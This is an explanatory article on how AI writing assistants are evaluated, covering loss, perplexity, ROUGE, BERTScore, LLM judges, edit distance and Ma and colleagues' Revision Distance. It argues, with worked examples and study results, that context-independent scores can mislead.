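# Human-centred evaluation of AI writing assistants: why context-independent scores can mislead users

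## How writing assistants are built and scored

An AI writing assistant is a system that drafts, continues, revises or comments on a person's text. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Developers usually compare assistants by scores: how well the model predicts text, how closely its output matches a text someone has judged correct, or what grade a second model gives it. Human-centred evaluation instead measures user experience (what using the assistant is like for the writer) and utility (how far it helps writers reach their own goals, net of the time and effort spent). Ma, Qing and colleagues (2024) argued for this shift in *From Model-centered to Human-Centered*. Whether the scores should be replaced depends on what they measure and what their inventors wanted them to do.

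### What people ask for

An AI writing assistant can draft a whole text, such as a letter to a landlord, but perhaps more often it works on a text that already exists. Inline suggestions appear at the cursor as the writer types and finish the sentence if the writer accepts them. Rewrites replace a passage the writer has selected. *WRAVAL*, an evaluation framework from Amazon (Benedict, Butler and colleagues, 2026), covers nine rewrite commands, including "professional", "shorten", "proofread" and "witty". Some assistants also comment on the text without changing it.

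Using AI for writing is now common. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll of 2,021 US adults, half of whom had used an AI service in the past week. Of those users, 59% had at some time used one for writing or editing. That is about three in ten of all adults polled, and it excludes anyone who had used AI for writing before but had not used AI that week. The poll question combined writing and editing, so it doesn't show whether people want new text or changes to their own.

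The best evidence of how people use writing assistants is a study of ChatGPT traffic, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a program to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Writing made up 40% of the work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those asked for changes to an existing text, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. David Deming, one of the study's co-authors, reported in the newsletter forklightning that writing accounted for 28.1% of all messages, including 10.6% that asked for edits or criticism of a text the user had supplied and 4.5% that asked for translation. The sample ends in mid-2025, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing*, published in August 2026, still lists writing among the three leading uses of ChatGPT, which has more than a billion users.

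The mix of requests varies with the task. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports a story-writing experiment in which participants began with an empty page. Of their requests, 38% were for editing, 30% for drafts of full stories, 14% for opinions or help with the plot, and only 3% for help with spelling or grammar.

### The model and the system

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, a program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) stresses that people interact with a system rather than with the model alone. The system consists of the model, a user interface, and a layer of "system logic" between the two.

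Their description of that layer is easy to follow with an example. Suppose a writer selects a paragraph and clicks "Shorten".

1. The system takes stock of the current state, meaning the text on the screen plus anything it has stored, such as earlier requests.
2. It builds a prompt, the text that will go to the model. The prompt might contain the paragraph, some of what surrounds it, and an instruction that the product's designers wrote in advance.
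3. It sends the prompt to the model along with certain settings. One of them, the temperature, controls how often the program picks a less probable token, and so trades variety against quality.
4. It displays what comes back, and waits for the writer's next action.

The writer never sees the instruction in step 2. Lee and colleagues note that a system can even impose a fixed prompt regardless of what the user types. Designers also choose how to display suggestions in step 4, including how many to show at once and how far they intrude on the page. The editor built for a writing experiment in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) is an example of a simple interface. Participants select a passage to revise, or place the cursor where they want the text to continue, and press a shortcut to open a window with the model's proposal. If they accept it, the editor copies the text into their document.

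Two products can therefore run the same model and behave quite differently. One product can also switch between variants of a model as the user presses different buttons. Benedict and colleagues describe a design for personal devices in which a single small model stays in memory and the system attaches a different set of extra parameters (adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) for each command, so that "professional" and "emojify" use slightly different models. This affects how to read the scores that follow, because loss and perplexity describe a model, while the others describe a text that the whole system may have produced.

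### Loss and perplexity

Training consists of showing the model real text and penalising it for failing to expect what came next. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. If the model gave it a probability of 1, the penalty is zero; as the probability falls towards zero, the penalty grows without limit. Development-time loss is the average over all N tokens:

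loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability of the first token given everything before it, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Perplexity restates the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

Take an email that begins "Thank you for" and goes on "your quick reply today". Treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gave the four words these probabilities:

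| Actual next word | Probability | Penalty (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| your | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| quick | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| reply | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| today | 0.125 | 2.08 |

The penalties add up to 4.85, and dividing by four gives a mean loss of 1.21. Raising e to the mean loss (1.213 to three decimal places) gives a perplexity of 3.36. Perplexity is usually pictured as the effective number of words the model is choosing between, because a model that spread its probability evenly over 3.36 words at every step would get the same result. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

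Training programs adjust a model to minimise its loss. After each batch of text, the program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Engineers also compute the loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is memorising its examples, and engineers need to stop training or change something. Researchers at IBM proposed perplexity in the 1970s to measure how hard a speech recognition task was. Engineers now use it to compare models on the same held-out text, provided the models split that text into the same tokens.

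### Matching a reference text

Both numbers can be computed without the model writing anything. The most common way to score text the model has written is to compute its similarity to a reference text, which the evaluators treat as the right answer. For a summary, the reference is usually a summary written by a person.

ROUGE is the best-known family of such scores. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) to evaluate computer-generated summaries automatically by counting the units they share with ideal summaries written by people. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, where recall is the share of the human-written summary that appears in the generated one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

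Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Monday" (eight words) and the assistant has written "on Monday the committee passed the budget" (seven words). The texts share six words, counting "the" twice because it occurs twice in each. They share two adjacent pairs, "the committee" and "on Monday", out of seven pairs in the reference and six in the output. The longest common sequence is "the committee … the … budget", which is four words long.

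| Score | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.53 |

Precision is the share of the generated text that matches the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum). Researchers who report a single ROUGE figure often mean F1, and many multiply it by 100, so 0.80 appears as 80.

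BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, was designed to recognise paraphrases by comparing meanings instead of matching identical words. A language model named BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its sentence. Tokens with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the tokens are. For each token in the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the generated text, and the average of the cosines for these pairs is the recall. Precision is calculated the same way, but starting from each token in the generated text, and the two combine into an F1 as before. In the example, ROUGE does not match "approved" with any word, whereas BERTScore can pair it with "passed" and give it most of the credit.

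### Grading by a second model

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade a text or choose between two. It needs no reference text, which makes it attractive for a command like "witty", which has no set of correct answers. The procedure in WRAVAL is typical. One model invents messages that need rewriting, the candidate models rewrite them, and a judge that took no part in either step receives each original with its rewrite. The judge's instructions cover accuracy, completeness, coherence and conciseness, with a three-point scale for each and a definition of every grade. The judge returns a justification and a score, and the software extracts the score. Benedict and colleagues added a separate check for outputs that answered the message instead of rewriting it. Finally, they compare the judge's grades with those of people to find out whether they can trust the judge.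 The human graders, who were colleagues at first, used a different scale: 0 meant that the output was not a rewrite, 1 that the grader could not use it, 2 that the grader would use it with minor changes, and 3 that the grader would use it unchanged.

### Levenshtein distance

Edit distance counts the steps it takes to turn one text into another. In the version Vladimir Levenshtein defined in the 1960s, each step inserts, deletes or substitutes a single character, and the distance is the smallest number of steps needed. Ma and colleagues give the example of turning "kitten" into "sitting", which takes three steps: replacing "k" with "s", replacing "e" with "i", and adding "g" at the end.

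A computer finds the minimum number of edits by filling in a grid with the distances between all the beginnings of the two words, shortest first. Each cell holds the smallest of three totals: one neighbour's distance plus one for a deletion, another's plus one for an insertion, or the diagonal neighbour's, plus one only if the two characters differ. The bottom corner of the grid holds the distance between the full words.

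Levenshtein was working on codes that survive transmission errors. Spelling checkers later used the same idea, because the word a typist meant is usually a short distance from the word typed. Researchers who study writing assistants use the distance to compare what the model proposed with what the writer kept. Long texts allow more edits than short ones, so they often convert the distance into a ratio, for instance by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. Identical texts then score 1, and "kitten" and "sitting" score 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) applied a Levenshtein ratio to paragraphs of political opinion that AI models had generated for British adults, who could edit the paragraphs until they reflected their views. The median was 0.96, so the typical edit left nearly every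 character in place.

### Who reads the numbers

Training engineers use loss to monitor a model, and may watch it on a chart for weeks while the model trains. It updates continuously and takes almost no extra work to obtain, since the training program has to compute it anyway.

A product team has to decide which model to ship and whether this month's version improves on last month's. If the team has reference texts, it can run ROUGE or BERTScore overnight on thousands of outputs. Without them, it uses a judge. In WRAVAL's results, on a scale from 0 to 100, the cloud model Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 94.5 across the nine commands, and Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a personal device, averaged 89.6. The scores for single commands are more useful to a team than the averages. Qwen3-4B scored 96.5 on "emojify" but 61.7 on "shorten", so a team that wanted to ship it would know to focus on "shorten".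 Extra training raised another small model, Phi4-4B, from 77.0 to 94.3 on that command.

Companies choosing an assistant for their staff and developers choosing a model to build on mostly see scores second-hand, in a vendor's announcement or on a public leaderboard. Benedict and colleagues also relied on published scores when they shortlisted models. They used the public benchmarks (standard test sets with published results) that were closest to writing tasks. The benchmark rankings tended to agree with those their own judge later produced.

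Researchers and product analysts compute edit distance from logs after the writer has finished. The writer normally sees none of these figures, only a proposed paragraph in a window, with one button to accept it and another to reject it.

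## What makes a score context-independent, and the argument against relying on it

A score is context-independent if it does not depend on the situation c, which covers who is writing, for what purpose, for which reader, and how much work the draft still needs. Such a score has the form S(y), where y is the generated text, or S(y, r), where r is a reference text.

Suppose an assistant drafts the email "Sorry, can't make Thursday. Next week?" A writer answering a close colleague can send it as it is, but one who has already cancelled twice on the same client needs something quite different. ROUGE and BERTScore give the draft the same score for both writers, as long as the evaluators keep the same reference text. Perplexity is also the same for both, because it depends only on the model and the words.

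An LLM judge that sees only the text gives a context-independent grade, and a human rater who sees only the text does much the same. If either is also given a description of the writer and the recipient, the grade can change with the situation. The edit distance between a draft and the version the writer kept also depends on the situation, because it measures the writer's own changes.

### From insufficient to misleading

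Ma and colleagues call a context-independent score "insufficient" for applications built on language models. They argue in prose, without numbered steps, but the argument comes down to this:

1. A writing assistant exists to serve its user.
2. How well a text serves the user depends on the user's situation.
3. Loss and similarity scores take no account of that situation.
4. Therefore such a score cannot show, by itself, how useful the assistant is.

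The conclusion follows from the premises. In the email example, the same score goes with different degrees of usefulness in the two situations, so no rule for turning the score into usefulness could be right for both writers. Premise 1 could be disputed, since an assistant also affects the employer who pays for it and the people who read its output, but adding their interests only makes the situation matter more. Premise 2 is weaker for some commands than for others. A misspelt name is a mistake in almost any email, whereas the success of "witty" depends heavily on who will read the joke. Defenders of similarity scores have the most to say about premise 3.

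The conclusion is also modest, because an insufficient score can still lead to the right choice. Suppose assistant A serves every user better than assistant B, some much better and others only slightly, and A also has the higher score. The score leaves out a great deal, but a team that relies on it still picks the right assistant. When the task is to choose, an insufficient score misleads only if it sometimes ranks two texts or systems in the wrong order, so that S(A) is higher than S(B) although B would serve the user better.

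A score might rank assistants A and B in the wrong order because it rewards something few writers want, in which case a better score could fix the problem. But the right order might vary between writers, with A better for one and B better for another. No context-independent score can then be right for both writers, because it gives them the same ranking.

### Two swapped citations

Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short literature review. The human-written reference begins "First, Authors A proposed a BERT-based method" and continues "Second, Authors B proposed a GPT-based method". (BERT and GPT are families of language models.) The generated text reports the same work in reverse, starting with Authors B and GPT. Each method is still attributed to the right authors, so the generated text contains no factual error, but the order of the argument has changed.

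ROUGE-1 is 100 because both texts contain the same 16 words (counting "BERT-based" as two, as ROUGE programs usually do). ROUGE-2 is also 100 because each swapped item has the same neighbours as before, so all 15 pairs of adjacent words appear in both texts. BERTScore is 99.

Ma and colleagues report ROUGE-L in their main experiments but leave it out here, and it does fall after the swap. The longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order omits the two author letters and the two model names, which leaves 12 of 16 words and a score of 75. So similarity scores are not all insensitive to the swap.

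Whether 75 is any help is another matter. Consider two more candidates, invented for comparison. One gets all the facts wrong: "First, Authors C proposed a CNN-based method. Second, Authors D proposed a tree-based method." The other rewords the reference and keeps its facts and its order: "First, Authors A introduced a method based on BERT. Then Authors B introduced one based on GPT." The F1 scores, multiplied by 100, are:

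| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right facts, order swapped | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Wrong authors and methods | 75 | 47 | 75 |
| Right facts, right order, reworded | 67 | 19 | 48 |

A writer who wants the reference's facts and order would choose the reworded version, which ranks last in every column. BERTScore is meant to credit rewording and might score this version higher, but the swapped text already scores 99 on it, so the reworded version could beat it only slightly.

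A careful developer could infer from the table's ROUGE-1 of 100 and ROUGE-L of 75 that the two versions use the same words in a different order. Neither score shows whether the order matters. If Authors B published first and the writer prefers to discuss the literature by date, the swapped version is better. It counts as worse in this example only because Ma and colleagues treat the human writer's order as the logical one.

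### Scores for revised scientific paragraphs

Invented sentences can show that a wrong ranking is possible, but not that it happens in practice. The best evidence that it does is *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 258 paragraphs from scientific articles, all of which the articles' authors had later revised. Each paragraph came with two alternative revision instructions, making 516 tasks. Six models carried out the tasks, and the researchers scored each result by its similarity to the author's revision.

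Ten people, three professors and seven PhD students, then compared the models' revisions in 1,548 pairs. They judged whether each revision followed the instruction, whether it was acceptable, and which of the two they would use if the article were theirs. If an annotator chose neither, a revision still counted as preferred if it was the only one they had judged acceptable or the only one they had judged to follow the instruction.

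The table shows the share of comparisons each model won next to its similarity scores. BLEU is a score from machine translation that resembles ROUGE. It measures the share of one- to four-word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference, and it penalises outputs that are too short.

| Reviser | Preferred by people (%) | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49.3 | 68.2 | 94.5 |
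| Llama 3 70B | 54 | 46.8 | 65.6 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52 | 51.7 | 69.5 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46 | 41.7 | 62.1 | 93.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 43 | 27.8 | 50.8 | 92.1 |
| CoEdIT-XL | 3 | 50.2 | 67.5 | 93.9 |
| No revision at all | not rated | 66.0 | 78.3 | 96.0 |

Jourdan and colleagues tried six similarity scores, and five of them gave their highest score to the original paragraph, returned unchanged. One of the five was SARI, which takes the original text into account and is meant to reward good changes. CoEdIT-XL, a small model trained specially for editing, came second of the six models on BLEU but won 3% of its comparisons. The researchers read its output and found that it mostly corrected grammar and typing errors, and sometimes deleted too much.

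This is probably because authors keep much of their wording when they revise. The original paragraph is therefore already close to the reference, and any substantial change risks moving away from it, even if the change is an improvement. Consistent with this, revisions that stayed closer to the original, as measured by Levenshtein distance, tended to have higher ROUGE-L (a correlation of 0.59) and BERTScore (0.57). Both metrics therefore tend to favour light edits, even when a writer has asked for a thorough rewrite.

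Jourdan and colleagues also checked how often each score matched the annotators' preference. With three possible outcomes (either revision, or a tie), random guessing matched it 33% of the time, ROUGE-L 41%, BERTScore 45%, and LLM judges choosing between the two revisions 56%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was −0.01 for ROUGE-L and 0.03 for BERTScore. The kappa between two annotators on which revision they preferred was only 0.33, so even an excellent score could not have come close to 1.

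The annotators imagined that the article was theirs, and all worked in one field, so the percentages may not apply to people revising their own emails. But CoEdIT-XL's failure is too large to attribute to taste. On a smaller scale, Ma and colleagues found that ROUGE scores were slightly higher for the academic paragraphs their experts had rejected.

### When the right order depends on the user

Those results show scores that are wrong for most people. Evidence that the right ranking changes from one user to the next is harder to find. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, looked for such changes using 1,881 questions from public benchmarks, each of which left out something relevant about the user. "Is coffee good for you?", for example, has a different answer for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers had language models supply the missing details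 as follow-up questions and answers about matters such as the user's expertise, the intended audience and the desired length. Raters then compared answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash under three conditions. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons each model won; the rest were ties.

| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | LLM judges: GPT-4o | LLM judges: Gemini |
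|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 49 | 39 | 53 |
| Raters only | 41 | 51 | 54 | 46 |
| Models and raters | 53 | 33 | 68 | 32 |

The middle row matters most because the answers are the same as in the top row and only the raters' knowledge has changed. The LLM judges reversed their ranking for this pair of models and for the other two pairs, but the human raters did not reverse theirs for any pair. The human sample was small, with 100 questions for each pair and condition, and changes of mind on single questions may have cancelled out in the totals. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people would rank the same texts differently if they knew more about the user.

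People did change their ranking for two of the three pairs when the models had also seen the context. The models wrote new answers for this test, so the reversal partly reflects their ability to adapt to context. It still matters when choosing a writing assistant, because a product that can read the thread a writer is replying to works under the conditions in the bottom row, and a test under the conditions in the top row could favour the wrong model.

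*Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, reports a more dramatic result, though it studied advice about health and money, not writing. Professionals in the two fields invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, and the researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions that anyone might ask. One illustration is "How can I get in shape for a big event?" A sensible diet plan suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. A rater given no information about the user scored the answers at about 5 out of 7 for safety ("safe"). When given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same rater scored the same answers at about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed the same or rose.

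The rater was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against those of human experts. The size of the drop is uncertain because the LLM judges tested by Malaviya and colleagues reacted to context much more readily than people did. The ranking of the three models also hardly changed. On financial questions, GPT-5 came first, Gemini second and Claude third, with or without the profiles. A company using the context-blind scores only to choose among the three would have chosen correctly.

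It would have gone wrong if it had read the 5 as a pass mark. This is a different way for a score to mislead, and it is more likely to affect people without experience of evaluation. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes the problem in machine translation, where professionals learn with experience roughly what quality a given score corresponds to. Newcomers may take a high score to mean that no critical errors remain.

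### What a reference text brings with it

A defender of similarity scores can object that premise 3 ignores where the reference comes from. Someone wrote it, usually in response to a particular request. An editor who shortens a paragraph for a particular journal considers the journal and its readers, and a draft that resembles the result reflects those considerations to some extent. In the notation above, the score is S(y, r(c)), so it depends on the situation through the reference. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) adopts this view for the task of making text more concise. It borrows the principle from the inventors of BLEU that a machine's revision is better the closer it is to a professional's, and cites faster feedback as the reason for automating the comparison.

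Some strong evidence supports the objection. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two models and vote for the better response. Several other models wrote reference responses to each request. With five references per request, the response with the higher BLEU score matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer response would have matched 65.1% of the votes. A reward model (a model trained on people's preferences to predict which response they will like) matched 76.7%, at much greater cost. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU.

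Chang and colleagues then trained models with BLEU as the reward, mostly on writing tasks. Averaged over four benchmarks, one 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for the same model trained with a reward model. People who compared the outputs of the two methods rated them about equally good.

BLEU probably does so well here and so badly on scientific revisions partly because the tasks differ. In revision, the original text already resembles the reference, so overlap mostly measures how little the model has changed. On Chatbot Arena, both responses are written from scratch, and one that shares facts and formatting with several good references is likely to be good itself. The references do have to be good. When Chang and colleagues used a single reference from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, lower than for always choosing the longer response.

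The references also reflect only what their writers knew about the situation. In this experiment the writers were models that had seen only the request, so the user's unstated purpose could not have affected the score. The references also cover only one acceptable answer, or five, and the review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes that widely used scores can penalise valid alternatives, including valid corrections of a text. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, adds that comparing output with human writing no longer makes sense if the output may be better than what a person would write, a problem that grows as models improve.

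### Cheap scores and rough rankings

Even developers who criticise scores need a practical way to compare versions of their software. A team that tries twenty versions of a prompt in a week cannot recruit writers to test each one, and it needs a measure that always gives the same result for the same text. Reiter would like to see many more studies of real-world impact and finds very few in the research literature, but still expects most evaluations in 2036 to use simpler and cheaper methods.

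The organisers of WMT, an annual competition for machine translation systems, have used automatic scores without relying on them too heavily. In 2025 they published an automatic ranking early to help participants write up their systems. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) called the ranking preliminary and said that one by human evaluators would replace it. They also warned that it probably favoured systems that generate several translations and keep the one an automatic measure scores highest.

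A score that is often wrong about single texts can still be right about averages, because random errors cancel out over thousands of texts. This supports another defence of scores, that a rough correlation with quality is good enough for ranking models. But the defence does not cover errors that consistently favour one system, because adding more texts does not remove them.

The results of Jourdan and colleagues contain an example of each. Among the five general-purpose models in their table, excluding CoEdIT-XL, the rank correlation between BLEU and the annotators' preferences is 0.7 (1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated). This is respectable, though it rests on five models. Including CoEdIT-XL lowers the correlation to 0.14. The score works tolerably well among systems that revise in a similar way, but fails when one of them tends to revise in a way that the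 score happens to reward.

Similarity scores were also useful for judging single texts. In the 214 pairs where both revisions followed the instruction but only one was acceptable, similarity scores identified the acceptable one more often than the LLM judges did. Jourdan and colleagues therefore recommend using a small language model to check whether a revision follows the instruction, and similarity scores to help distinguish between the revisions that do.

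Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, offer a more general way of combining people and scores. People rate the output of two systems on a small number of inputs, and an automatic score covers those and many more. The estimated difference in quality between the systems is

estimate = λ × m₁ + (h − λ × m₂)

where m₁ is the average difference in automatic score on the inputs that nobody has rated, m₂ is the same difference on the rated inputs, and h is the average difference in the human ratings. The weight λ sets how much influence the automatic score has.

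Suppose people have rated 200 requests, and the score covers those and 9,800 others. On the 9,800, assistant A scores 4 points higher than B. On the 200, A scores 3 points higher, but people rate B 1 point higher, so the score is 4 points more favourable to A than people's ratings are. With λ = 1, the estimate subtracts those 4 points from A's lead on the 9,800, giving 4 + (−1 − 3) = 0, a tie.

For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average, even if the score is badly biased. The score makes the estimate more precise, so fewer human ratings are needed. When the unrated inputs far outnumber the rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and the automatic differences. A correlation of 0.63 saves about 40% of the ratings, while 0.3 saves only 9%. A negative correlation also helps, because λ can be negative.

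This is a good defence of context-independent scores, but it is consistent with Ma and colleagues' conclusion, because the score is never used alone. The method also corrects the score only towards whatever people measured. Gao and colleagues used outsiders' ratings of translations, but the same mathematics could use the minutes a writer spent on the draft, or the writer's own report of how useful it was. The choice matters because, in one experiment, outside raters gave their highest marks to the summaries that users went on to edit most.

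### The alternatives are numbers too

Ma and colleagues object to a "numerical score", but the metric they propose, Revision Distance, is also a number, since it counts edits. Editing time and the average answer on a satisfaction survey are numbers too. Their objection makes more sense as two questions about any number: what goes into it, and whether someone who doubts it can trace it back to the text.

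They make the second point by contrasting a ROUGE score of 50.5 with a Revision Distance of 3. The 3 comes with a list of edits (remove one reference, simplify the account of another, add an analysis of a third), while the 50.5 doesn't show a developer what to fix. The contrast is a little unfair to ROUGE, since a program can easily highlight the words that matched. Chang and colleagues did this with BLEU, and traced its higher score for one answer about the world's population in 2000 partly to the figure 6.1, which the answer shared with the reference. But this kind of trace only produces a list of shared words, from which a developer could learn only to make the text more like the reference.

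The inputs to Revision Distance are closer to those of the older scores than its name suggests. Ma and colleagues instruct their model to act as the user, but they give it only the draft and, where there is one, the reference. The instructions do not describe the actual writer or the people who will read the text, so the same draft and reference would get the same count for a different writer.

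## Revision Distance: counting the edits a draft still needs

Revision Distance is the number of edits a language model proposes to bring a draft up to a standard, so a lower number means a better draft. Ma and colleagues adapted the idea from the Levenshtein distance, which counts single-character edits. They count changes that a writer would think of as one decision, such as cutting a digression or moving a citation.

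### From a draft to a number

The procedure needs two language models, one to write and one to stand in for the user.

1. The model under test writes a draft.
2. GPT-4 receives the draft, usually with a reference text, and an instruction to revise it. Ma and colleagues tell it to ignore grammar and word choice and to concentrate on content and structure.
3. GPT-4 returns a list of edits in a format that a program can read. Each edit has six fields: the name of the action, a description, the level of the text it applies to, the intention behind it, the original passage and the revised passage.
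4. If an item combines two changes, such as "simplify and reorganize", Ma and colleagues split it in two.
5. The length of the list is the Revision Distance.

They set GPT-4's temperature to 0 so that the list varies less from run to run. They had first tried GPT-3.5, but it struggled to follow the instructions about logic and coherence. GPT-4 did better, but they call its cost considerable.

When there is a reference text, GPT-4 revises the draft towards it. For academic paragraphs, Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the draft more similar to the reference without copying sentences, and to make only edits that expand, simplify, compare, group or reorder what the draft says about the cited papers. For emails and letters, they told it to compare the draft with the reference, mark the draft's problems and fix them. When there is no reference, GPT-4 marks and fixes whatever problems it finds,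 judging the draft against an ideal version that it never writes out.

Ma and colleagues define Revision Distance as the number of edits a user must make before the text reaches a predefined quality threshold. But none of their prompts includes a threshold, and their procedure doesn't minimize the number of edits. Any correct program will compute the same Levenshtein distance for a given pair of texts, while Revision Distance depends on when GPT-4 stops proposing edits. Another model might stop sooner or split the same changes into smaller edits.

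The instruction to ignore word choice also suits some texts better than others. A draft email to a client whose meeting the writer has already cancelled twice may need only a warmer tone. Fixing that could take the writer ten minutes without adding any edits to the count.

### One edit in full

Ma and colleagues print an example from a paragraph about semantic textual similarity, the task of measuring how close two texts are in meaning. The human-written reference goes straight to the methods of earlier studies and then discusses four papers. The draft opens with a definition, introduces a family of models, and describes SICK, a test set by Marelli and colleagues. One of GPT-4's edits deals with this opening:

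| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Simplify |
| Description | Remove the details about the family of models and the SICK test set |
| Level | Reference (what the draft says about a cited paper) |
| Intention | Simplify |
| Original passage | Three sentences, 88 words |
| Revised passage | One sentence of 25 words on the many computational models in earlier work |

A developer can read the two passages and understand the complaint that the draft spends too long on background, but can also disagree with it. The revised sentence no longer cites Marelli and colleagues, presumably because the reference text doesn't, but a researcher who had used SICK would want to keep the citation.

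The whole item counts as one edit. "Reorder" also counts as one, and it was the only edit GPT-4 proposed for the two swapped citations, which had scored 100 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

### Four sets of drafts

In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues compared a "weak" and a "strong" writer on each of two tasks. For the easy task, Mistral-7B (weak) and the larger Mixtral-8x7B (strong) wrote 147 emails, letters and articles. The hard task was to write 90 "Related Work" paragraphs, which place a scientific paper among earlier studies. GPT-4 wrote these twice from the abstracts of the papers concerned, using a plain prompt for the weak version and chain-of-thought prompting, which breaks a task into steps, for the strong one. In the strong version, GPT-4 first recalled what it knew about the subject, then drafted three segments from different perspectives, then combined everything into a paragraph.

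GPT-Score in the table is a grade from a language model. Higher is better for every measure except Revision Distance.

| Measure | Easy: weak | Easy: strong | Hard: weak | Hard: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 50.53 | 51.65 | 31.62 | 29.78 |
| ROUGE-2 | 19.52 | 22.06 | 7.64 | 6.86 |
| ROUGE-L | 26.74 | 29.21 | 15.09 | 15.59 |
| BERTScore | – | – | 57.36 | 56.36 |
| GPT-Score | 90.56 | 88.63 | 87.67 | 87.47 |
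| Revision Distance | 3.20 | 2.79 | 3.94 | 3.73 |

Revision Distance is lower for the strong writer on both tasks, by about 60 edits over the 147 easy texts and 19 over the 90 paragraphs (one edit for every five paragraphs).

Ma and colleagues' abstract says that the metric is consistent with ROUGE, BERTScore and GPT-Score on the easy task, but their results support this only for ROUGE. They did not compute BERTScore because many of the texts exceeded its limit of 512 tokens. GPT-Score disagreed with the metric, falling from 90.56 for the weak model to 88.63 for the strong one, Mixtral. Mixtral probably did write the better emails, so the disagreement may be due to a flaw in GPT-Score.

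On the hard task, ROUGE-L was the only other measure to improve. Ma and colleagues conclude that the rest work poorly on difficult writing, which follows only if the chain-of-thought paragraphs were better. They report checking that the strong writer produced the better text in most pairs, but do not say how many.

Another problem is that the prompt given to GPT-4 called the reference "human-written", but the references for the easy task were almost certainly chatbot replies. Ma and colleagues state that their references were either human-written texts or ChatGPT outputs, but don't say which tasks used which. The easy texts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. *WildChat* (2024), by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, reports that the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo in about 76% of the conversations and on GPT-4 in the rest. A user who asks a chatbot for an email usually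 has no finished version to offer as a reference.

The figures 3.20 and 2.79 therefore most likely count the edits that separate one model's email from another's. WildChat's follow-up messages contain some evidence of what its users wanted, but Ma and colleagues did not use them. About 41% of its conversations continue after the first reply, and a user who then asked for a shorter or more polite version was identifying an edit the draft still needed.

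### What a percentage change can show

Ma and colleagues claim that Revision Distance distinguishes between models better than the other measures. As evidence, they compare how much each measure changed, in percent, between the weak and the strong writer. On the easy task, they report a change of 14.7% for Revision Distance and at most 11.5% for the others.

The 14.7% is the difference of 0.41 edits divided by 2.79, the strong model's count. Dividing by the weak model's figure, as one normally would for a change from weak to strong, gives a different winner:

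| Measure (easy task) | Change as % of strong model's figure | Change as % of weak model's figure |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| ROUGE-2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Revision Distance | 14.7 | 12.8 |

For the hard task, the paper calculates the percentage difference in Revision Distance by dividing by the weak writer's count, which gives 5.3%, but for ROUGE it divides by the strong writer's score.

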